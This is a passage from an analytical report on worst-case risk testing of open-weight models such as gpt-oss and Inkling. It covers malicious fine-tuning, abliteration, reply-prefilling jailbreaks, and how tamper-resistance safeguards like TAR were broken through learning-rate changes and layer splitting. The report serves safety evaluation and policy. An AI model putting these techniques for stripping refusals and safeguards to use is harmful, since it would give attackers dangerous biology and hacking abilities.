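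s × √(2 ln K)

when the errors follow a normal distribution. In their experiment s was 0.023 for a single run, so the best of 26 versions could look up to 0.06 better than it really was. That is nearly half of the 0.13 that the improved scaffold added for the smaller Qwen model. (The researchers guarded against this by averaging four runs and measuring the chosen version again.) An outsider's announcement of a record score on a released model may lack such checks. In a real attack the distinction matters less, because a flaw that someone found by luck is still a flaw they can use.

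### The same weights, measured again months later

The best evidence about later gains would come from testing one released model every year, on the same tasks, with the best methods available at the time. Few long-running tests of this kind exist. Most studies, including the one by Wei and colleagues, compare several methods at a single point in time.

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss provides a rare second measurement, but this time the outside score was lower than the developer's. OpenAI released the model in August 2025 in two sizes and reported that the larger one solved 62.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, the same weights scored 26% with a general-purpose scaffold. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) identified a major cause from the leaderboard's records: the model had tried 860 times to use a file-editing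 tool that the scaffold did not provide.

OpenAI had not disclosed which tools it used in its tests. Mavrin worked them out by running the smaller model without tools and recording which ones it tried to use. He then built a scaffold with those tools and the message format the model had learned in training. The smaller model scored 60.4%, compared with OpenAI's published 60.7%. As far as Mavrin knew, nobody outside OpenAI had reproduced that result by March 2026, seven months after the release.

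The argument that a test score is a lower bound depends on attackers being able to repeat whatever the testers did. Outsiders could not do this for gpt-oss until one person worked out how OpenAI had run the model and published the setup. A developer that keeps its test methods secret may therefore delay attackers, but the delay can end for all of them as soon as someone publishes those methods. Mavrin matched OpenAI's score but did not exceed it, which fits METR's finding that there are fewer easy ways to improve a well-trained agent.

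The Llama experiment covers a longer period, about two years, and suggests the opposite, since a new training method succeeded where standard ones had failed. But those were small models with very low scores, and the test didn't measure dangerous abilities. The repeat measurements use different models and tasks, so they can't be combined into a yearly rate of improvement, and none concerns biology.

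## Worst-case testing before release: gpt-oss and Inkling

A developer can attack its own model before releasing it. In 2025 OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models, to make it as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning. The company published the original weights that August, after concluding that even the altered model stayed below OpenAI's danger threshold. The AI company Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study before it published the weights of its Inkling models in July 2026.

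Earlier open-weight releases often included the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this rate describes the released version, while a determined attacker will use an altered one.

### The assumed attacker

The study assumes an attacker who has technical skill, knowledge of machine learning and good training software, and who can collect examples of dangerous tasks. The attacker has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing but can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

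According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, a seven-figure sum like the assumed attacker's budget. The attacker could not train such a model mainly because they lack the expertise, the data and the money for failed attempts.

OpenAI's researchers acted as attackers. They used the company's software for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat whatever earned a high score. Few outsiders have comparable software, so in this respect the test was harsher than most real attacks would be.

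The researchers covered biology and hacking. They left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, a model's ability to speed up AI research, because gpt-oss was not close to the threshold and had already received a lot of training on related tasks.

### Two stages of training

OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing by giving it unsafe requests and rewarding it for complying. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on a test of graduate-level science questions.

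The researchers then tried to make the model more skilled. For biology, they trained it to search the web while it reasoned, because browsing had substantially improved earlier models' scores on such tests. They also trained it on public and internal biology questions. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

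For hacking, the model practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, the same kind of competition exercise that Wei and colleagues used. It worked in a terminal with standard security tools and could browse the web, though OpenAI blocked every site it found that held solutions. OpenAI reserved the professional-level challenges for the final test.

The researchers compared the results with o3's, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a hosted model.

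OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It did not maliciously fine-tune these models, so their scores understate what an attacker could do with them. The comparison therefore tends to exaggerate how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

### Results in biology

The expert levels in the table come from the model card and the study. The fine-tuned model clearly beat experts on only one of the four tests.

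| Test | Expert level | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% (80th-percentile expert); 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| Errors in published protocols | 42% (median expert); 54% (80th-percentile expert) | Below both |
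| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |

On the long-answer test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After its refusals were removed and the extra training was done, the same model scored higher than the experts. A developer that tested only the released version would have missed an elicitation gap of more than 20 points. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser, and attackers much weaker than the one they assumed could do both.

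The model's ability to find errors in protocols was harder to improve. Even after training on material made for the purpose, it scored below the experts on both protocol tests. One of these tests was new. For it, scientists wrote down procedures they had used themselves that were not available online, then described what would happen if someone carried out a step wrongly. Twelve other experts with doctorates provided the human score.

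More inference compute did not raise scores on the tacit knowledge and troubleshooting tests either. To test this, the researchers had several copies of the model answer each question independently and took the most common answer.

The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests, although according to the model card, o3 scored higher on tacit knowledge too. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

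Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include. OpenAI tested them itself and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Without these two releases, gpt-oss would have looked like a bigger step beyond existing open-weight models.

### Results in hacking

Malicious fine-tuning hardly improved the model's hacking. Its score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and ended 3 points below o3's. OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps. Without hints, o3 and every version of gpt-oss scored zero on these. The paper indicates that hints led to some successes, but the model card reports that no model solved any range even with hints.

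The methods that had worked in biology helped little in OpenAI's hacking tests. The released model never refused in these tests, so removing refusals gained nothing. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of runs, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work as an agent, so this result fits METR's earlier finding that a well-trained agent is hard to improve.

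The researchers also trained the model to imitate successful runs by a forerunner of o3, and they had it propose several options for each step and choose the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

An attacker could also simply try again. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. (A caption in the paper refers to a 50% target instead.) The estimate comes from fitting this formula to the measured scores:

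success rate after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α).

p is the chance of success on one attempt. The exponent α accounts for repeated attempts tending to fail in the same way. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and the formula is the earlier one for k independent attackers. The smaller α is, the less each new attempt adds. The table shows the results for an invented p of 7%.

| α | Success rate after 12 attempts | Attempts needed for 75% |
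|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 20 |
| 0.6 | 28% | About 140 |
| 0.5 | 22% | About 365 |
| 0.4 | 18% | About 1,600 |

The scores in the last three rows are only 10 points apart after 12 attempts, but the number of attempts needed to reach 75% differs more than tenfold. Wallace and colleagues note that their hacking scores have margins of error of several points. The model card mentions 16 runs per challenge, so if the fitted curve rests on those runs, 367 attempts is far outside the range that OpenAI measured. The true number could easily be a few times smaller or larger.

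The estimate, which the paper calls naive, also assumes that the success rate approaches 100% if the attacker keeps trying. If the model could never solve a third of the challenges, no number of attempts would raise its success rate to 75%.

Even if the estimate of 367 attempts is right, it's not much of an obstacle for the attacker OpenAI had in mind. At $10 per attempt, the average cost of a run in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, 367 attempts would cost $3,670. Wallace and colleagues accept that a well-resourced attacker could afford this many attempts when privately searching open-source code for flaws, but they think needing so many would deter someone who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

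### What the study left out

Wallace and colleagues give three reasons they may not have reached the model's maximum ability. Their training sets were small and uneven, with many cryptography challenges but no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolds were simple, while other researchers had improved results with scaffolds that track progress and delegate parts of a task to other agents. Specialised security software might also have helped.

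They also did not try to restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of gpt-oss's training data by removing some harmful material, especially on hazardous biology. An attacker might put such documents back through further training. The researchers found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability, even though OpenAI had also roughly halved several ordinary biology datasets for gpt-oss and not for o4-mini. This suggests that more ordinary biology text would not help an attacker much. It is weaker evidence about the hazardous documents, which no version of gpt-oss in the study had learned from.

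Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and the researchers warn that their estimates are noisy. They also warn against judging each release only by what it adds to existing open-weight models, because a series of small increases in capability could reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out.

"Worst case" here means the worst a strong team could achieve in mid-2025 with the methods it chose. The study did not try to forecast gains from later methods. An attacker in 2026 could, for example, use a newer model to improve on OpenAI's simple scaffolds, as Tian and colleagues did with Kimi K3.

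### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22, and OpenAI counts nine of those as adopted, while METR's table shows eight adopted and one partly addressed.

The review led OpenAI to correct an early version of the test on published protocols, which had overestimated the model's performance, and to run all the models again. OpenAI also added the training on protocols with inserted errors after METR asked for material closer to that test. METR cared about this test in particular because o3 had already exceeded the expert level on the other three of OpenAI's four biology tests. That gpt-oss still couldn't match experts at correcting protocols was therefore probably important to OpenAI's decision.

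It is hard to tell how much this matters, because OpenAI has not published the scores at which it would class a model as "High". METR asked for clear criteria and raised the matter again after the paper came out. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Without the thresholds, outsiders can't work out how far below them the fine-tuned model fell, or how much it would later have to improve to cross them.

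OpenAI also limited the reviewers to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. This ruled out slow work, such as having specialists write a large new training set, which an attacker with years to spare could do. OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven suggestions for getting better performance from the model but only two of its six for extra tests. It rejected a proposal to choose the best of several outputs in every test because it expected little gain.

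METR began its work from an early draft with results for o4-mini, because OpenAI had not yet run the gpt-oss experiments. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR removed a reference to the unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, but it says its conclusions did not change.

METR did not have to consider attackers who benefit from the work of someone richer. This exclusion matters especially for weights that stay in circulation. In METR's example, a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for legitimate reasons and then publishes the new weights. An attacker who could never have paid for that training could download them.

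### What outsiders have got out of gpt-oss since

Outsiders soon removed gpt-oss's refusals. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of "abliterated" versions have appeared. Abliteration suppresses refusals by editing the weights directly, which is much cheaper than the reinforcement learning OpenAI used.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested abliteration on a version of the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, further trained for military use. Abliteration raised the share of questions the model answered by 66.5 percentage points and lowered its scores on other military tasks by an average of 2% in relative terms. This supports OpenAI's finding that removing refusals only slightly reduces a model's ability.

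There is less evidence on skill. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b for comparison with one of Meta's own models, allowing ten attempts at each task and up to 15 minutes per attempt. gpt-oss-120b solved 11 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public set of professional-level hacking exercises, and 2 of 12 private tasks that required exploiting a flaw in a program. It did not take over any of ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box, even though Meta told it what kinds of flaws the machines contained and supplied the result of any intermediate step it failed.

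These low scores are consistent with OpenAI's, but they aren't a fair check on OpenAI's estimate because Meta tested the released model without fine-tuning it, gave it only two basic tools and used different tasks. OpenAI had used Cybench to decide when to stop training, not for its final test.

Meta also noticed what it calls "soft refusals", in which gpt-oss described a strategy in general terms without carrying it out. OpenAI had reported no refusals in its hacking tests, but if it missed soft refusals, it may have mistaken some of them for lack of skill. The effect was probably small, since training the model not to refuse didn't meaningfully improve its results in those tests.

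A fair check would apply the best methods of 2026, including fine-tuning, to the released weights and then rerun OpenAI's professional challenges and biology tests. None of this outside work has done so, and more than a year after the release, its results neither confirm nor refute the estimate of 367 attempts. OpenAI withheld the fine-tuned weights and described its training only in outline to avoid helping attackers, which also makes its work harder to check. Mavrin had to reconstruct OpenAI's tools just to reproduce a harmless programming score.

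### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights on 15 July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was also previewing a lighter model, Inkling-Small, whose weights would follow after testing. The company released the Inkling-Small weights on 30 July.

Inkling-Small needed its own assessment because more people can run it and it is better than Inkling at some tasks. Its most compact version needs at least 180 gigabytes of graphics memory, while Inkling's needs 600. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), it scored 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, compared with 77.6% for Inkling.

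Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of testing. The company's staff tested the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and whether the models could apply it in realistic settings. Four outside organisations received early access to Inkling: Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company also ran a fine-tuning study to bring out the models' worst-case abilities.

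Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) refers to "refusal-suppressed variants" that the company used to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. This corresponds to the first stage of OpenAI's study, but the card mentions no equivalent of the second, in which OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking. If Thinking Machines only removed refusals, it measured the abilities Inkling already had but not those an attacker could add.

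The company concluded that neither model was likely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It did not treat this comparison as sufficient, and also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, could make harmful abilities easier to use. OpenAI had counted gpt-oss's text-only input as a limit on its usefulness in laboratory work that depends on seeing the results. Inkling accepts images, so this limit does not apply to it.

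Neither Inkling card gives scores for dangerous abilities. Their safety scores come from tests of how the models respond to harmful and harmless requests. Inkling, for example, scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, but an attacker with the weights can remove these refusals. The missing scores also make the assessment hard to check later. Someone who gets a much better hacking result from gpt-oss can show that OpenAI's estimate was too low, but Inkling has no published figure to compare with a new result.

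Thinking Machines has since made it easier for outsiders to study its models. It offers up to $50,000 in credits on Tinker, its fine-tuning service, for safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*).

### Which developers publish worst-case tests

Practice varies even among developers that publish a safety assessment.

| Model | Refusals removed for testing | Trained to raise dangerous skills | Scores for dangerous abilities |
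|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | Published |
| Inkling and Inkling-Small (Thinking Machines) | Yes | Not mentioned in the model cards | Not in the model cards |
| Code World Model (Meta) | No | No | Published, for the unmodified model |

In its report on Code World Model, an open-weight programming model, Meta says it left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. OpenAI assumed nearly the opposite. Meta's assumption is hard to defend for published weights, because a user without expertise can download a copy that an expert has altered. Meta acknowledges that a fuller test of hacking ability would include malicious fine-tuning and says it plans to include such results in future.

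Meta tested all the models in the same way, without fine-tuning any of them. Code World Model solved 10 of the 40 Cybench challenges, one fewer than gpt-oss-120b. The comparison supports Meta's conclusion that the release added little to the existing risk, but it provides much less evidence about how dangerous Code World Model could become if someone trained it further.

OpenAI did not repeat its study for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models it released in October 2025 for sorting content according to written policies. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* explains that the company made them by fine-tuning the gpt-oss models without adding any biology or cybersecurity data, so it applied the earlier worst-case results to them. That is reasonable for models released only two months later and unlikely to have gained dangerous skills. The argument would be weaker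 after two years, because attackers would have better methods even if the models had not changed.

Özcan and colleagues write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. The companies may have run tests and kept the results private, in which case the public has only their judgement to rely on.

Outside testers fill only part of this gap, because they often measure whether a model will help rather than how useful that help would be. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* covers 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and includes two versions without safeguards as a worst case. Each model got one chance to answer each question. FAR.AI's 2026 tests of two large Chinese models also measured willingness. *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers could bypass DeepSeek-V4-Pro's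 safeguards at least 98% of the time. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that writing the opening of the model's reply raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should publish results with and without safeguards, and notes that companies and outside evaluators rarely test both. Comparing the two results indicates how much the safeguards accomplish.

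## How far the comparison between data and models holds

Publishers of de-identified data and developers of open-weight models both test against the attacks they know about, then lose control of the copies after release. The cases differ more in what an attacker can gain and who is harmed.

| | De-identified data | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| What the publisher releases | Records about people, without their names | Weights that anyone can run and alter |
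| What the attacker brings | Outside information about the same people, and methods for matching it | Training data, software, computing power and elicitation methods |
| What counts as a break | Linking a record to a person, or learning something private about them | Raising a dangerous ability above the level the developer judged acceptable |
| Who bears the harm | People in the file, and sometimes their relatives | Potentially anyone, including people with no connection to the release |
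| Whether the publisher can undo the release | No, once others have copies | No, once others have copies |

A data publisher also knows everything in the original file. If every protection fails, the attacker gets those records and the names attached to them. A model developer can't list everything its weights could do under the best possible elicitation, so it doesn't know how bad the worst outcome would be.

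### Knowledge that attackers bring with them

Sweeney used a voter list to find Governor Weld's hospital record, but Weld's diagnoses had to come from the insurance file. Someone attacking a model can supply the dangerous knowledge themselves by training the model on it.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured the cost of restoring abilities lost through data filtering. Protein language models learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text. The researchers trained models with up to 3 billion parameters (weights) on data with and without viral proteins. Leaving out the viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them but hardly affected predictions about other proteins. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing sequences restored nearly all the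 lost performance. For the largest model, this cost $47 to $79 in computing.

The knowledge of viruses came from the added data, but starting from the existing weights still avoided most of the training compute. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, the original training of the largest model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10^18 operations), while restoring the lost performance took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs. At the same price per operation, training the model from scratch would cost about $19,000.

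For judging a release, how much work it saves attackers matters more than whether a later gain counts as extraction or new training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) leaves out attackers who can spend a large share of the compute used to train the original model, because they could train their own model without safeguards. Better public training data also helps people who start from a different model, so a developer shouldn't attribute all later gains to its own release.

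### Harm by degrees and over time

An attacker's inference about a person is either true or false, even if the attacker is unsure of it, whereas a model's ability is a matter of degree. AOL user 4417749 either was Thelma Arnold or was not, and the patient who was 90% likely to have liver cancer either had it or did not. Raising a model's score on a laboratory test from 20% to 25% may make no practical difference, but another five points could matter a great deal if they bring the model to the level where it can guide a novice. Developers turn this scale into a yes-or-no question by setting a capability threshold.

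According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the right threshold depends partly on how well a society can withstand and recover from misuse. The same ability can be above the threshold in one society and below it in another. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and software companies can fix the flaws that a hacking model would find. But nobody can make a leaked HIV diagnosis secret again, although a law can forbid employers to act on it.

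Publishing weights can help with these preparations, because defenders get the model too. Under the framework, the benefit depends on whether defences improve and spread faster than the models' abilities and attackers' access to them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that there is a narrow window for this work while threats from open-weight models are still fairly limited. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes preparation as a repeated cycle that starts with identifying and forecasting risks. An elicitation gap can delay that first step, since people are unlikely to prepare for an ability they think a model lacks.

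Time also affects the two kinds of release differently. A medical history can stay sensitive for decades, and a genome also reveals something about a person's children. An old model matters less once newer ones can do the same things, which affects the decision to publish its weights. But weights that could help someone make a pathogen in 2026 could still do so in 2036, even if by then they added little to what other models offered.

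### Differential privacy

For data, there is a form of protection that does not depend on predicting the attacks. Differential privacy requires the publisher to add randomness, so that the published result would have been almost as likely without any one person's data. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) sets out the definition. Let M be the random procedure that turns a dataset into a published result. M is ε-differentially private if, for all datasets x and x′ that differ in one person's data, and for every set S of possible results,

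Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The smaller ε is, the less any one person's data can affect the result.

Suppose a survey asks people whether they have cheated on their taxes. Each person tosses a coin in private. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Someone who cheated then says yes with probability 3/4, and someone who didn't says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and it is the same for a no, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

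From knowing Bob, an attacker puts the chance that he cheated at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Bob's published answer of yes triples the odds to 1 to 3, so the attacker should now put the chance at 25%. A faster computer can't improve this estimate, because nobody recorded how the coin fell. The researchers can still estimate how many people cheated overall. If the true share of cheats is p, the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + p/2, so 3,000 yes answers from 10,000 people imply that about 10% cheated, give or take about 2 percentage points.

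Any attack on the published result M(x) is some calculation f that turns the result into a conclusion, and the guarantee holds for every f, including those nobody has thought of yet. For any set T of conclusions, f(M(x)) falls in T exactly when M(x) falls in the set of results that f turns into conclusions in T. The definition limits the probability of every set of results, so the same limit applies to the attacker's conclusions.

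Outside information does not weaken the guarantee either. If Bob's accountant leaks information, the attacker may start from 60% instead of 10%, but Bob's answer still multiplies the odds by at most 3. *Differential Privacy* (2014) lists as a key benefit that the guarantee assumes nothing about what the attacker knows, and *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020) adds that it holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) calls differentially private systems "future proof".

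Several releases about the same person weaken the protection by a known amount, because their values of ε add up. If Bob answers a second survey on the same question with new coin tosses, two yes answers multiply the odds by 9, which raises the attacker's estimate from 10% to 50%. With k-anonymity, by contrast, two hospitals that each followed the rule could together reveal with certainty that Alice has cancer.

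Differential privacy does not hide general facts. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) explains that an attacker draws the same conclusions whether or not a particular person's data is in the file. If a study shows that smoking causes lung cancer, an insurer can apply that finding to a smoker who never took part. The guarantee also depends on choosing a small ε and on correct software. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that a lack of standards can make differential privacy hard to use well. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) help organisations judge sellers' claims, such as the claim that re-identification will be impossible.

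### Whether AI has an equivalent

Training a model with differential privacy limits the influence of any single record or document, but a dangerous ability usually draws on many. If 1,000 documents teach the same technique and the privacy parameter ε is 1 for each document, leaving them all out could change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^1000, which is no limit in practice. The method can protect people whose data is in the training set, but it can't ensure that the model lacks an ability or limit what an attacker teaches it afterwards.

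A comparable guarantee for weights would have to limit how much they help. It might require that, for every possible method,

cost of reaching the ability without the weights ≤ c × cost with the weights,

where a c close to 1 means that the release saves the attacker almost nothing. In the protein experiment, the cost without the weights was roughly 240 to 400 times the cost with them, even though the developers had filtered out the relevant data. A low c may be impossible for any useful model, because general skill in biology saves work on harmless and harmful tasks alike.

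*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that no existing method for making weights resist harmful training comes with a theoretical guarantee. Developers instead rely on safeguards they have tested against particular attacks. The two main approaches are to keep dangerous material out of the training data and to train the finished model to resist tampering.

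### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to see whether the effects of filtering the training data would last. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on biological threats, which cut 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. A gentler version, used in the final phase, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier that kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. The filtered models knew much less about the chosen topics and did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests.

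The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text missing from their training data. Several hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored none of the knowledge, which suggests that it was missing from the weights.

However, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a run of ten thousand steps costs only about $50, provided the attacker already has suitable data and can do the training. In their experiments, the cost of recovery rose with model size, so they think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

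An attacker can also give the model the missing information along with the question. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models the summary of a paper that contained the answer, the models did well. Adding circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that anyone who can find the right text could read it without the model, which limits how much the model adds.

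Filtering therefore works much like deleting a column from a data file. It protects well if the attacker can't get the deleted data elsewhere, but poorly if they can download it, a case OpenAI did not test for gpt-oss. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the data itself. This might work for protein data, because training the group's models on other virus families did not teach them to handle the family that was left out.

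Choosing what to remove from training data is difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents can discard a lot of good text.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by training a model on filtered data while repeatedly pushing it away from the unwanted knowledge. They used medical papers as a harmless stand-in for dangerous text. To match an unfiltered model on medical papers, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as one trained with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the models in *Deep Ignorance*, the $50 attack would cost about $1,000. That would deter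 some casual users but not an attacker with a budget in the millions, like the one OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to protect a model after its main training with a method called TAR. They first suppressed its knowledge of a dangerous subject. Then, in each of 750 rounds, they simulated short fine-tuning attacks and adjusted the weights so that the model would still fail on that subject after an attack. They also tried to preserve its ordinary abilities during this training.

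The unprotected model, Llama 3 8B, scored 70.5% on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing scores 25%. With TAR, the average score after 26 attacks was 35.2%, compared with 61% to 66% for the other safeguards tested. TAR also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 67.3% to 54.7%.

A real attacker would keep the best result, not the average. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of the original attacks on an updated TAR model. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the order of the training examples. The scores varied widely, and the best run of each attack exceeded 60%.

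Qi and colleagues found that TAR worked partly by making the first training steps so large that they damaged the model. They avoided this damage and made the attack reliable with a small change, increasing the learning rate (which controls how far each step moves the weights) over the first 100 steps instead of 30 and then gradually lowering it. Fine-tuning on ordinary biology text also largely restored the score, so much of the dangerous knowledge was probably still in the weights.

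TAR had side effects that the original tests missed. The updated model's score on maths word problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions, such as what microbiology is. An earlier version had a different weakness. Its biosecurity score rose from about 25% to more than 45% when the researchers put the questions in the model's usual chat format.

Rosati and colleagues retested ten earlier safeguards in 2026 and found that every one failed at some learning rate. The table shows how many training steps a model needed to reach 60% on biosecurity questions. The researchers stopped training after 510 steps.

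| Learning rate | Unprotected Llama 3.1 8B | TAR | Filtered *Deep Ignorance* model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 93 | Not reached | No result |
| 0.000005 | 30 | 126 | No result |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 66 | Not reached |
| 0.00003 | 10 | 66 | 126 |

A tester who tried only the lowest learning rate would have concluded that TAR worked. The result for the filtered model is hard to compare with the 10,000-step result in *Deep Ignorance*, although it looks much worse. O'Brien and colleagues trained even their unfiltered model only until it scored about 50% on these questions, so a filtered model that reaches 60% has probably learned more than the filter removed.

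Rosati and colleagues also built a safeguard and proved that attackers can undo it. As a simplified example, suppose part of a model multiplies its input by 2. The developer replaces the 2 with two numbers applied in a row, 20,000 and 0.0001, whose product is also 2. The model behaves exactly as before, but raising the second number by just 0.0001 now doubles the output. Training steps of ordinary size therefore break the model, while training with steps small enough to avoid this makes almost no progress.

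An attacker who understands the trick can multiply the two numbers back together. Rosati and colleagues prove that disguising the trick would not help for long. If the safeguard enlarges some value in the weights to M, the attacker can replace each layer of the model with k layers and reduce that value to M^(1/k). With M = 10,000 and k = 4, it falls to 10. The model grows in proportion to k, so the attack needs more computation but remains feasible. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, and the researchers conclude that a stronger safeguard would have to work differently.

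*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests that Waterloo and FAR.AI ran on 21 open-weight models, five of them with added safeguards. The researchers tuned each of nine attacks separately for each model and counted a result only if the attack lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%. Every model's worst result exceeded 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for harmful answers. The TAR safeguard lowered the worst result by 0.12, but the protected model scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the original. The study covered safeguards that make models refuse, so its results do not apply to filtering.

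Some safeguards did better against weaker attacks. When the attack used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful examples, a tuned safeguard called Booster reduced one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such methods may keep companies from accidentally removing safeguards when they adapt models for their own use.

### Which conclusions carry over

Failed attacks are weak evidence of safety for models, just as they are for data. TAR held up on average against 26 attacks, but four months later another team broke it by repeating some of them.

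Like data publishers, developers should say which attacker a safeguard is supposed to stop. Qi and colleagues compare this to a rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim for a model would specify the attacker's budget, training data and methods. The rating for a safe stays useful because the owner can buy a better safe when the tools improve. A developer can't replace weights that people have already downloaded, so its claim would also need a date.

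Differential privacy, the main remedy for data, has no equivalent for models. A statistical office that uses it knows how much protection will remain against any future method, while a model developer can only make attacks harder by an uncertain amount. The harm from a released model is also less permanent than the harm from released data, because newer models and better defences can make an old model less important.

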